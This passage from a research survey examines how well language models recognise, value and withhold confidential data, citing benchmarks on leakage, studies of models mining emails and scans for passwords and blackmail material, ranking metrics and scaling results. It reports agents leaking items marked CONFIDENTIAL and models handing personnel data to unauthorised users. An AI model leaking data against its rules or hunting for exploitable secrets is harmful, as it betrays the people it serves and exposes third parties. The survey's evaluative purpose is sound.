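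Document length caused some of the misses. The models read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each cable, but half of the sensitive cables had at least 276 words. A follow-up paper, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), combined two models and also used the end of each cable and a check of the full text. This system found 93.5% of the sensitive cables.

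In Strategic 16K, every cable has a dependable record of how officials judged it, and those officials knew about current negotiations and sources. Companies rarely record such a judgment for every file, so even a very good cable classifier couldn't simply be retrained on company documents.

### Archives and legal privilege

Archivists worked on this problem before modern language models existed. Before they release government records, they have to check for information that could still cause harm, such as what a source told a diplomat. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) describes classifying cables from four US embassies paragraph by paragraph and giving each document the highest classification found in any paragraph. The same approach would suit a long contract with a single secret clause.

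In their follow-up, Zainab and colleagues list a balanced accuracy of 0.70 for the classifier in McDonald's 2019 thesis on reviewing government records. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sensitive records found and the share of harmless records passed, so guessing would score about 0.50. A score of 0.70 is too low to release records without a human check. But McDonald also found that reviewers worked faster and more accurately when software helped prioritise the records, so a classifier that makes many errors can still help them.

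Lawyers make a similar judgement when they decide which documents a client can withhold in a lawsuit. A company in a US lawsuit generally has to hand over relevant documents, but it can withhold confidential messages in which it asked its lawyers for legal advice. Whether an email is privileged in this way depends on who wrote and received it, why they wrote it, and whether anyone has since shown it to outsiders.

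Legal privilege, like trade secret status, depends on facts that may not be in the document, but the company can supply many of the facts about privilege. For example, a model with a list of the company's lawyers can tell an email to one of them from an email to an engineer with a similar name. Trade secrets are harder to recognise because they depend on what competitors don't know, and nobody can give the model a full list of that.

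### Do models protect business information unprompted?

Other tests measure whether models withhold company information. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) created two fictional companies in Salesforce, a program that firms use to manage customer records. The researchers gave models access to the records as assistants and asked them 480 questions that they should refuse to answer, about other customers' details, internal figures and confidential company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies.

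Huang and colleagues first gave the models their usual instructions, then added guidelines to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows how often the models refused at the company that sells to other businesses.

| Model | Refused with usual instructions | Refused with added guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% |
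| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% |

With the usual instructions, the models protected almost no confidential information. This is a serious problem for a company that lets customers talk to such an assistant, but it doesn't show that the models failed to recognise the information as confidential. With different instructions, GPT-4o-mini went from refusing none of the questions to refusing most of them, although its parameters stayed the same. It may have recognised a pricing strategy as confidential all along, but treated the user as entitled to see it or prioritised helpfulness.

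The increase isn't clear evidence of recognition either, because the added guidelines may have specified what to look for. A model can also raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. This probably explains only part of the increase, since performance on two ordinary tasks fell much less than refusals rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on those tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. Llama 4 Maverick's 1.7% is ambiguous too, since the model may have recognised the information and ignored the guidelines.

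Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested whether models follow the access rules they are given. They invented a company with 45,233 employees and asked the models for details such as salaries and marital status. Under the rules, employees could see their own data, supervisors could also see their staff's, and the personnel department could see everyone's.

Grok-2 gave the required refusal to 65.5% of unauthorised requests, GPT-4o to 57.6% and Llama 3.3 70B to only 24.1%. Llama answered 97.5% of authorised requests correctly, so it seems to have given data to almost anyone who asked. GPT-4o-mini also scored low on unauthorised requests, at 34.6%, but many of its wrong answers were malformed or invented rather than leaks.

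*ACCESS DENIED INC* does not show whether models protect information unprompted because, as in PasswordEval, the models only had to apply the rules in their instructions. Its data are also personnel records rather than trade secrets. *CI-Work* (2026) covers more of the relevant material, including trade secrets and pricing analyses, but it too examines how workplace assistants pass information on.

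Clear labels don't reliably make models more careful. In 44 of the 1,182 cases in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), the sensitive item carries a banner such as "CONFIDENTIAL" and an explicit prohibition. Only three of the ten AI agents leaked less in these cases than in the others. The 44 cases may have been harder in other ways, so they don't prove that labels are useless. But an agent that leaks an item after reading such a banner has a problem with discretion or with following instructions, which better recognition of secrets wouldn't fix.

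A tester can separate a model's ability to recognise confidential data from its ability to withhold it by asking the model, in a new conversation, whether each record it wrongly disclosed is confidential. If the model answers correctly, the disclosure was probably not a failure of recognition. The tester should mix in harmless records to catch models that call everything confidential.

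## Can models tell what data is worth?

Nobody knows how accurately models judge the value of private data, because no published benchmark has a sound ground truth for it. There are good ways to compare two rankings of files, but there is no correct ranking to compare a model's ranking with.

### Five yardsticks

A file has no single correct value, because its value differs between parties and changes over time, even for the same party. A competitor will stop needing the paint maker's curing temperatures once it has run its own trials. The *Guide to Data Valuation for Data Sharing* from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, notes that data may also become worth more as organisations discover new uses for it. A label such as "worth €50,000" could therefore be right for only one party, and only this month.

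A tester can still choose one measure of value and score a model's answers against it. The table applies five such measures to three of the paint maker's files.

| Yardstick | Accounts server password | Sick-leave sheet | Curing temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the firm from a leak | Large until someone changes it | Moderate | Large if a rival uses them |
| Likely penalties | Small, unless it exposes personal data | The largest of the three | None |
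| Cost of replacement | A few minutes' work | An afternoon's work | Months of trials |
| Market price | Depends on what the server holds | Hard to sell | Only a few possible buyers |
| Expert ranking | An IT manager might put it first | A personnel manager might put it first | A chemist might put them first |

Harm to the owner is the measure closest to what a defender wants to know, but estimating it means predicting who would get the file and what they would do with it. Firms seldom find out whether the prediction was right, since customers who leave after a breach rarely say which file made them leave. This measure also omits harm to other people. A leak of the sick-leave sheet would hurt the twelve employees on it much more than it would hurt the firm.

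The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. But regulators also consider how the company behaved, so a careful firm can avoid a fine for a leak that would bring a careless one a large penalty. Estimates based on the maximum fine, including some extortion groups' legal analyses, therefore overstate the risk. The owner of a leaked trade secret usually isn't fined.

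The cost of replacement is easier to estimate, because the firm knows its wages and laboratory bills. IMDA distinguishes the cost of reproducing an exact copy of the data from the cost of getting something equally useful. Both figures measure the loss of the only copy, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Replacement cost is more helpful as a limit on what a competitor would pay for the temperatures, since the competitor could run the trials itself. It fails completely for a diagnosis, because a doctor can write the diagnosis down again in a minute without restoring the patient's privacy.

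Market prices would be the most objective measure of what data is worth, but companies buy and sell data relatively rarely, according to Frontier Economics' *The Value of Data Assets* (2021). Secrets are especially hard to sell, because a buyer who reads the table of temperatures before paying no longer needs to pay. A thief can also sell the same data several times, so the price of one copy may be far below the total harm.

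Expert rankings are the most practical choice for a benchmark because experts can rank every kind of file in one list and use what they know about the firm. But experts tend to notice the risks their own field deals with, and no later event reliably shows which of them was right. An average of their rankings is therefore a summary of opinion, though it may still be the best answer available.

Economists have similar trouble valuing the data of whole countries. *Valuing Data* reports that studies put investment in data at anywhere from 1% to 3% of output, and that arbitrary assumptions explain much of the difference. Methods based on income or market prices are better in theory but hard to apply. Estimates for a single file are likely to be worse, because errors can't cancel out as they can across many files.

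### Searching emails, scans and photos

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, May 2025) tested whether models can find the items in a person's data that a criminal could profit from. They argued that criminals who now make much the same threat to every victim could use models to tailor the threat to each person. The study relied mostly on models from 2024, so it shows what was possible about two years ago.

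Most of the tests used the Enron emails, about half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees. The researchers compared how well language models and Google's DLP tool find passwords.

| | DLP tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Precision | Just below 70% | Above 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The models also did better on credit card and social security numbers. The study can't show how many passwords both methods missed, and people emailed passwords more freely in 2002 than they do now. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the gap between the methods rather than the counts.

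The gap was much wider in some other languages. The researchers translated 1,000 of the emails, half of which contained passwords. The DLP tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. It found 233 passwords in Japanese, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. These were translations of American office emails, though, and people who write in Arabic or Bengali may mention passwords in ways the test didn't cover.

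Scanned pages gave a similar result. In March 2025 the US government released 2,343 files on the assassination of President Kennedy, containing 83,741 scanned pages of typing, handwriting and images. A model that read the page images flagged 767 different numbers as social security numbers, and 708 of them were correct, a precision of 92.3%. It also read a handwritten number on a poor scan.

For comparison, the researchers converted the pages to text with Tesseract, a popular program for reading scans, and ran a DLP tool on the result. Tesseract transcribed 369 of the numbers correctly, but the DLP tool recognised only 142. It relied on nearby words such as "social security number", which Tesseract had often garbled or moved away from the digits. The researchers took the list of correct numbers from the model's own finds, so the comparison doesn't measure how many the model missed. The model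 also refused to transcribe 1,067 pages, which may have contained more numbers.

The results for photographs depended heavily on the collection. One of the researchers supplied 540 phone pictures from 2024. The models used them to work out relatives' identities, dates of birth, addresses and professions, and found medical information on a scanned invoice. The researchers then had a model search a million random images from LAION, a public collection of about five billion web images. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. Most of the rest were stock photos and similar pictures, such as mock credit cards.

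That is a precision of about 6%, even though the model wrongly flagged only about one harmless image in 5,000. Real financial documents were so rare that false alarms still outnumbered them. At roughly one cent per image, the search cost about $10,000, or over $800 for each real document found.

Sound recordings were cheaper to search. A model searched 680 Enron recordings, about 23 hours of audio, for up to $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including what sounds like a plan to invent a reason for a shutdown.

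Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each employee's emails and described that person's relationships with the people they wrote to. From remarks scattered across many messages, it inferred that one employee was having a secret relationship with a colleague, which Carlini and colleagues judged to be correct. No other model they tried found the relationship reliably, and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the entire collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

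A keyword search would be very unlikely to make such an inference. But we can't calculate an error rate from a single success, and the study doesn't report how many secrets the model missed or how many ordinary friendships it misread. The Enron emails have also been public for about two decades, so the model may have seen them, or discussions of them, in training. Most importantly, the model's task was to describe relationships, and the researchers picked out this one as material for blackmail. So although the experiment is good evidence that a model can uncover a valuable fact, it is weak evidence that the model can judge the fact's value.

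### When is a costlier tool worth it?

Carlini and colleagues didn't need to know what a password is worth. They asked how much it would have to be worth for the language model to justify its higher cost. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of genuine finds by the cheap and the costly tool, C₁ and C₂ their costs, and v the value of one extra find. The costly tool pays for itself if

v × (N₂ − N₁) > C₂ − C₁

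With the rounded Enron figures, the model finds about 300 extra passwords for at most $98.50 more, so it breaks even if each one is worth about $0.33. Carlini and colleagues put the threshold at $0.40 for passwords and $4.48 for credit card numbers, which implies that the model found far fewer extra card numbers.

They assumed that checking the results costs nothing. A defender has to pay someone to do it, which adds a term for the number of flagged items, F, and the cost of checking each one, r:

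v × (N₂ − N₁) > (C₂ − C₁) + r × (F₂ − F₁)

Suppose a security officer who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes on each item, so r is $1. Suppose also that 300 and 600 are the numbers of genuine passwords.

| | DLP tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine passwords | 300 | 600 |
| Items to check | 429 | 632 |
| Cost of the search | $1.50 | $100 |
| Cost of checking | $429 | $632 |
| Total cost per genuine password | $1.43 | $1.22 |

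The model costs over 60 times as much to run, but each password it finds costs less in total because the officer spends less time on false alarms. The 300 extra passwords cost about $1 each, which is well worth paying if even a few of them open an important server, but not if they all expired years ago.

Precision matters even more when the officer's time is fixed. If she can check only 400 items, she will find about 280 passwords with the DLP tool and 380 with the model.

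Falling model prices make the search cheaper, but not the checking. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 search would cost about $8 after one year and $0.60 after two, less than the DLP tool. The threshold, including checking, would drop from $1.00 per password to about $0.70 in the first year and then hardly move. If checking were free, it would drop from $0.33 to $0.02 in the first year.

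Cheaper models make a bigger difference when the search is the main expense. If inferring relationships from the Enron emails cost $3,000, the same fall in prices would reduce that to about $230 after one year and $18 after two. Carlini and colleagues thought the attacks they studied were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but expected this to change soon. They may have underestimated how soon, because they cite a 9- to 900-fold fall in prices over three years, while Epoch AI, the research group behind those figures, gave them as rates per year.

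Other measurements show prices falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 listed prices and found that, after adjusting for quality, they fell by roughly half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text to do the same job.

Both findings can be true because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. A defender who only needs to find passwords can switch to any cheap model that does it well enough and should save a lot, while one who always buys the newest model may save nothing. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the cost of reading email may fall at a different rate.

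### Scoring a ranking

The break-even calculation treats every password as equally valuable, but triage requires ranking items by value. Suppose the paint maker's managers rank eight files by their value to a competitor and divide 100 points among the files. Two models then rank the same files.

| File | Managers' points | Managers' rank | Model A's rank | Model B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing temperatures | 40 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
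| Pricing formula | 25 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Supplier prices | 15 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Customer complaints | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Launch plan | 6 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Sick-leave sheet | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety sheet | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Canteen menu | 0 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The sick-leave sheet gets only three points because a competitor has little use for it, although it may be the most sensitive file in the folder.

Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair:

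τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of files, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. Eight files make 28 pairs. Model A reverses six of them, four because it ranks the curing temperatures too low and two because it ranks the complaints too low. Its tau is (22 − 6) / 28, or 0.57.

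Model B also reverses six pairs, so it gets the same tau score, even though its mistakes are all among the five least valuable files and Model A ranks the most valuable file fifth.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives more weight to the top of the list:

DCG = Σ v_i / log₂(i + 1)

The sum is over positions in the model's list, and v_i is the value of the file in position i. A file's value counts in full in first place, at 63% in second and at 39% in fifth. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the normalised score, nDCG, which has a maximum of 1. Model A scores 58.1 / 71.2, or 0.82, and Model B scores 70.4 / 71.2, or 0.99.

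The share of total value in the first k files is easier to explain to a manager:

share(k) = (v_1 + … + v_k) / (total value of all files)

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Best possible | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| nDCG | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Share of value in first 3 files | 46% | 80% | 80% | 37.5% |
| Share of value in first 5 files | 89% | 85% | 95% | 62.5% |

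Model A's nDCG is 0.82, but a random order averages 0.69, so testers should report that average too. Which model is better also depends on how many files a reviewer can read. Model B's first three files hold a far larger share of the value than Model A's, but Model A is slightly ahead after five because its top five files include the curing temperatures.

DCG and the share of value both depend on the points, which are the least certain part of the answer key. Suppose the managers kept the same order but gave eight points to the top file, seven to the next and so on down to one. Model A's first three files would then have 81% of the points that the best three have, instead of 58%. The files don't show which scale is right. If experts agree on the order but not on the amounts, tau is the safer measure, even though it gives mistakes at the top no extra weight.

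### A test of usefulness and sensitivity

Search engine researchers already use these measures on private email. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026) provides 129,821 Enron emails for testing search engines that should return useful messages without exposing personal ones. The researchers wrote 50 descriptions of what a searcher might want, such as how Enron employees booked flights. Paid participants rated emails as highly, partially or not relevant to each description.

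Relevance to a party's stated need is a simple form of value to that party, so this collection comes closer to testing value than a list of sensitive files does. But it has no ratings of what an email is worth. Its sensitivity labels are only yes or no, so an email about a colleague's lunch plans could get the same label as one about a serious illness.

McKechnie and colleagues recommend a version of DCG that subtracts a penalty for every sensitive email in the results. They also report the ordinary scores separately, which makes the trade-off easier to see. The best ranking model had an nDCG of 0.74 for its first ten results, which included an average of 0.81 sensitive emails. Filtering the results with T5, a small language model trained for the task, cut that average to 0.28 and barely changed the nDCG.

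Larger models did much worse than T5 when asked to label the emails as sensitive without such training. Qwen 2.5 72B found 33% of the sensitive emails with 21% precision, while T5 found 76% with 60% precision. People had labelled only 1,702 emails for sensitivity, and another T5-based model labelled the rest. When tested on the human labels, that model found just 53% of the sensitive emails, with 47% precision. The comparison is therefore unfair to Qwen, because the T5 filter was trained on labels from a similar model and Qwen may have been marked wrong for some correct answers.

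The evidence on usefulness is more encouraging. McKechnie and colleagues had a small Llama model rate relevance too, then ranked 56 search systems twice, once using the human ratings and once using the model's. The two rankings had a tau of 0.62, so they agreed on the order of roughly four out of five pairs of systems. A model's ratings can therefore be good enough on average to compare search systems, though they may still be wrong about any particular email.

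### Decoy files

What intruders choose to open is another possible source of answers. A honeyfile is a fake document that a defender places among real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so opening it triggers an alarm. Honeyfiles work only if they look worth stealing, a quality that researchers call enticement.

Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues (2022), in *TSM*, proposed a way to score enticement from the text alone. Their program first extracts the main topic words from the real files around the decoy. It then compares every word in the decoy with every topic word, using lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings, and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. Finally, it adds up the similarities above a threshold and divides by the number of pairs:

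E = (sum of all similarities of at least δ) / (decoy words × topic words)

A high threshold, δ = 0.9, worked well because it removed words only vaguely related to the topic. Earlier scores just counted shared words, but the program compares meanings, so a decoy can score well even if it paraphrases the real files.

Timmer and colleagues tested the score on 1,800 real documents, which were Australian customs notices and academic papers about theatre, computer architecture and plants. They generated 498 decoys from these documents and another 160 filled with placeholder Latin. Decoys scored higher against real files on their own subject than against those on other subjects, and the Latin decoys scored close to zero.

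These results show that the score detects a shared subject, which helps a decoy turn up when an intruder searches for that subject. They don't show that anyone would want to steal the decoy. For example, a fake canteen menu in a folder of canteen menus would probably score well. Timmer and colleagues planned to test the score on people, and noted that the field had no standard data set to check it against. Their follow-up on file names, Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues (2024), measures a third quality, how well a decoy's name blends in with its neighbours.

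In an earlier study that Timmer and colleagues describe, 40 students acted out a theft from a desktop computer. Whether they opened a decoy depended more on how easily they noticed it than on how enticing it was. *Honeyquest* (2024) used questionnaires, a quicker method, to find out which traps look tempting. It tested 25 deception techniques and 19 real security risks on 47 people.

The most realistic evidence comes from *Sweeter than honey* (2024), which used decoy Gmail accounts to attract real hijackers. Accounts that promised access to other platforms drew more attempts, and sooner. Hijackers gained full access to only 12 accounts, because most hijackers didn't complete the second login step. The experiment therefore measured what hijackers expected to gain before they saw what was inside.

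Using intruders' choices as the ground truth for a file's value has the same limitation. A thief usually decides what to open from its name and location, and the contents may turn out to be worth little. The file that attracts a thief may also not be the one whose loss would hurt the owner most, and an automated attacker that copies everything reveals no preference. Researchers could still use decoys to test whether a model can predict which of several files people will open first, which is a narrower question with a checkable answer.

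## Does the skill grow with model size?

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually judge private data better, often because they raise fewer false alarms. The evidence for further gains above roughly 70 billion parameters is weak. A small model trained for one task can match a much larger general-purpose model.

### What a fair comparison needs

The Pythia models differ only in size, so comparing them helps isolate its effect. *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts the real email addresses that these models reproduce from their training data. The count rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. A newer training method can't explain this increase, but the test measures memory rather than judgement.

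Studies of judgement usually rely on commercial model families, in which models of the same generation share most of their training. To isolate the effect of size, every model should also get the same prompt and items and run at the same numerical precision. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 10,500 questions about access to employee records, but ran its small Qwen3 models compressed to four bits and most of the others at full precision. Any difference in scores between these two groups therefore mixes the effects of size and compression.

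Models also differ in how readily they flag data as private, so a larger one may find more only because it flags more. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the recall of small specialised detectors at the same false-positive rate, 0.1% on real chatbot conversations. General language models usually give a label rather than a score with an adjustable threshold, so testers have to report both recall and false-positive rate.

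Most closed models can't be placed on a size curve because their developers don't publish parameter counts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates minimum sizes for 21 of them from how much well-known text they have memorised. The estimates for Google's and Anthropic's main models are above 400 billion parameters, but a minimum doesn't show how much larger they are.

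Even comparing models that differ only in size may not reveal a separate skill at judging private data. A larger model may do well on a privacy test just because it reads and follows instructions better. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general ability researchers extract from many benchmark scores is often little more than a proxy for model size. A company choosing a data loss prevention (DLP) tool has little need to separate the two, but anyone asking whether this skill grows faster than others does.

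### LLMSec-DB scores by size

LLMSec-DB, the collection of 300 invented snippets hidden among researchers' comments, gives scores for three pairs of open-weight models with known sizes. The table uses exact-match accuracy, which requires every label on a snippet to be right. To compare pairs with different size ratios, it also gives the gain per tenfold increase in parameters:

gain per tenfold = (A₂ − A₁) / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁)

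A₁ and A₂ are the two accuracies, and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of parameters.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B: 54.7% | Qwen-2.5 72B: 80.0% | 25.3 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B: 55.7% | Gemma 3 27B: 65.7% | 10.0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: 76.0% | Llama 3.1 405B: 80.0% | 4.0 | 5 |

The Llama result may overstate how sharply gains slow with size, because the smaller model is the newer version and better training may have raised its score. Gains also have to shrink at some point, since a model that scores 80% can't gain another 25 points.

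A few models also break the expected order. GPT-5 Nano scored 76.7% and GPT-5-mini 71.3%, although OpenAI sells Nano as the smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.0% to 75.0%. Mixtral 8x7B scored 54.0%, below the 59.0% of Mistral 7B, which has far fewer parameters.

### Which gaps could be chance?

Another set of 300 snippets would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason:

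SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 80% on 300 snippets, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 2.3 percentage points. If two models' errors are independent, the gap between their scores has a larger standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. A gap is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

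| Comparison | Gap (points) | Margin for chance (points) | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B and 72B | 25.3 | 7.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 11.4 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 10.0 | 7.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 Nano | 5.4 | 7.0 | No |
| Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 7.9 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B | 4.0 | 6.6 | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B and GPT-5 | 2.7 | 6.2 | No |
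| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash Lite | 2.0 | 6.8 | No |

All three exceptions could be luck, and so could the gain from Llama 70B to 405B. By the same calculation, GPT-5's lead over each of the next seven models is too small to be sure of. Even a gap that passes the test may be luck, because 25 models make 300 pairs, and about 15 of them would pass if all the models were equally good.

The margins are probably too wide, however, because the models were all tested on the same snippets and tend to get the same ones wrong. A tester who has the individual answers can compare two models more precisely by counting only the snippets that one got right and the other got wrong. GPT-5 got eight more right than Qwen 72B. If only GPT-5 was right on ten snippets and only Qwen on two, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the split was 24 to 16, the gap would still be eight,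 but the probability would be about 27%. Without the individual answers, it would take about 1,600 snippets for a gap of 2.7 points to be as large as the margin.

### Finding more or flagging less?

The small Qwen model's main weakness on credentials was false alarms. It found 47 of the 50 credentials but raised 26 false alarms, a precision of 64%. The 72B model found all 50 with two false alarms, a precision of 96%. The three extra finds could be chance, but the drop in false alarms almost certainly isn't.

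| Model | Credentials found (of 50) | False alarms | Personal data found (of 44) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 47 | 26 | 36 | 24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 50 | 2 | 44 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 | 27 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 18 | 44 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49 | 5 | 44 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49 | 2 | 44 | 11 |

Gemma shows the same pattern on credentials, though less strongly. On personal data, the larger Qwen model found more of it and raised fewer false alarms, while size made little difference to Gemma or Llama. In Telkamp and Hulsebos's study of table columns, however, going from Qwen3 8B to 14B raised the detection step's recall but lowered its precision.

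It is not safe to draw conclusions about model size from the counts for network identifiers. The results published by Dubniczky and colleagues list six unrelated models in consecutive rows, from Mixtral 8x7B to Llama 4 Scout. From each row to the next, correct finds fall by exactly one, while false alarms and misses each rise by exactly one. This pattern would be very unlikely in real measurements. Exact-match accuracy also depends on this label, so if the counts are wrong, those scores may be slightly wrong too.

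### Other tests of judgement

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, the widest range within one family. It used 97 invented scenarios about information that concerns several people, such as a group photo or a contact list, and asked each model, in five wordings, whether sharing the information would be appropriate. The two largest models tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, each marked all the answers, including their own, so the table gives ranges.

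| Model | Correctly judged sharing inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.9–65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.5–70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88.0–89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 72B | 91.1–95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6–77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.8–75.7% |

The dip at 7B may be chance, because five wordings of one scenario aren't independent tests. The jump to 14B is much too large to explain that way. But sharing is inappropriate in every scenario, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The larger Qwen models' higher scores could therefore mean that they are more discerning or just more cautious. Llama didn't improve with almost nine times as many parameters.

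Larger models did not always score higher when asked who else the information concerned, a question with varied answers. Llama's score rose from 55–59% at 8B to 79–80% at 70B, but Qwen's fell from 73–74% at 14B to about 61–64% at 72B.

Size seems to help most with details that have no fixed format. *Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) tested how well three Qwen2.5 models identify personal details in passages of about 150 tokens. The 7B model identified 99% of social security numbers but only 23% of postal addresses. The 14B model identified 83% of the addresses, and the 32B model identified all of them.

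Longer documents widened the gap between small and large models. Gu asked multiple-choice questions about the personal details in a text, such as how many phone numbers it contained. When the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 63% to 60% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 60% to 59%, but Mistral 24B's dropped from 57% to 44%. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 54% and Llama 30%. Qwen2.5 14B scored 8% at 32,000 tokens, the most it can accept. Guessing among five options would give about 20%, so Qwen probably often failed to give a usable answer. These models come from different families, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

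Larger models also agree more with each other when they rate how sensitive a text is. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* reports an agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.83 between Llama 70B and Gemma 12B, 0.55 between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter one, and 0.13 between two 1-billion-parameter models. Each figure comes from a single pair of models, and agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. The models as a group tended to rate texts as more sensitive than people did, so two of them could easily agree on a rating that is too high.

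Redaction gives less support for the idea that larger models judge better. In *RedacBench*, after one rewrite, GPT-5-nano had removed 51.9% of the protected facts and 28.5% of the harmless ones. The rates were 63.4% and 42.8% for GPT-5-mini, and 72.3% and 51.3% for GPT-5. The gap between the two rates was 23 percentage points for nano and 21 for the other two, so the larger models removed more facts but were no better at choosing which ones.

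### Size and disclosure

Larger models can be worse at keeping data private because they are better at reading the data. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 500 cases with documents such as passports, payslips and contracts. In each case, one request required the model to use private details in a task, such as verifying someone's identity, and another asked directly for one of those details. The privacy score is the share of these direct requests for which the model did not disclose the detail.

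| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, image documents only | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 23.8% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 58.6% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.6% | 76.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 76.2% | 75.5% | 8.8% |

The smallest model completed only 11% of the tasks with images, and a model that can't read a passport number can't disclose it. Part of its higher privacy score therefore reflects poor reading rather than discretion. Between the 8B and 32B models, neither score changed by more than chance would explain.

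In InternVL3.5, another open-weight family, task completion doesn't rise steadily with model size. The 2B model completed 52.8% of the tasks, the 4B model 25.4% and the 38B model 69.0%. The published averages of this family's task and privacy scores don't match the scores themselves, so at least one of those columns contains an error.

TRAP tests discretion rather than recognition, and its basic instructions didn't tell the models to protect anything.

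### Newer training, reasoning and fine-tuning

Newer training can make up for a good deal of size. On LLMSec-DB, NVIDIA's Nemotron 9B scored 70.3%, 15.6 points more than Qwen-2.5 7B. Qwen's scores rise by 25 points per tenfold increase in size, so at that rate the two billion extra parameters would explain less than three of those points. The remaining gain is about what tripling a model's size would give, though NVIDIA's different training data and methods may matter as much as the model's age.

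Newer models aren't always better. Qwen3 235B scored 78.7% on LLMSec-DB, about the same as the older Qwen-2.5 72B, but it raised two false alarms on personal data, compared with 11 for the older model. The LLMSec-DB results include no models from 2026, but TRAP includes one, GPT-5.4-mini, which completed 72.6% of the tasks and had a privacy score of 10.4%. The older GPT-5-mini completed 75.8% and had a privacy score of 10.0%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

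Giving a model more time to work on an answer can also help. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) measured how often assistants leaked private details, adjusted for how helpful they were. It tested the same models unmodified, with a prompt to reason about what was appropriate to share, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training.

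| Model | Ordinary leakage | With reasoning prompt | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

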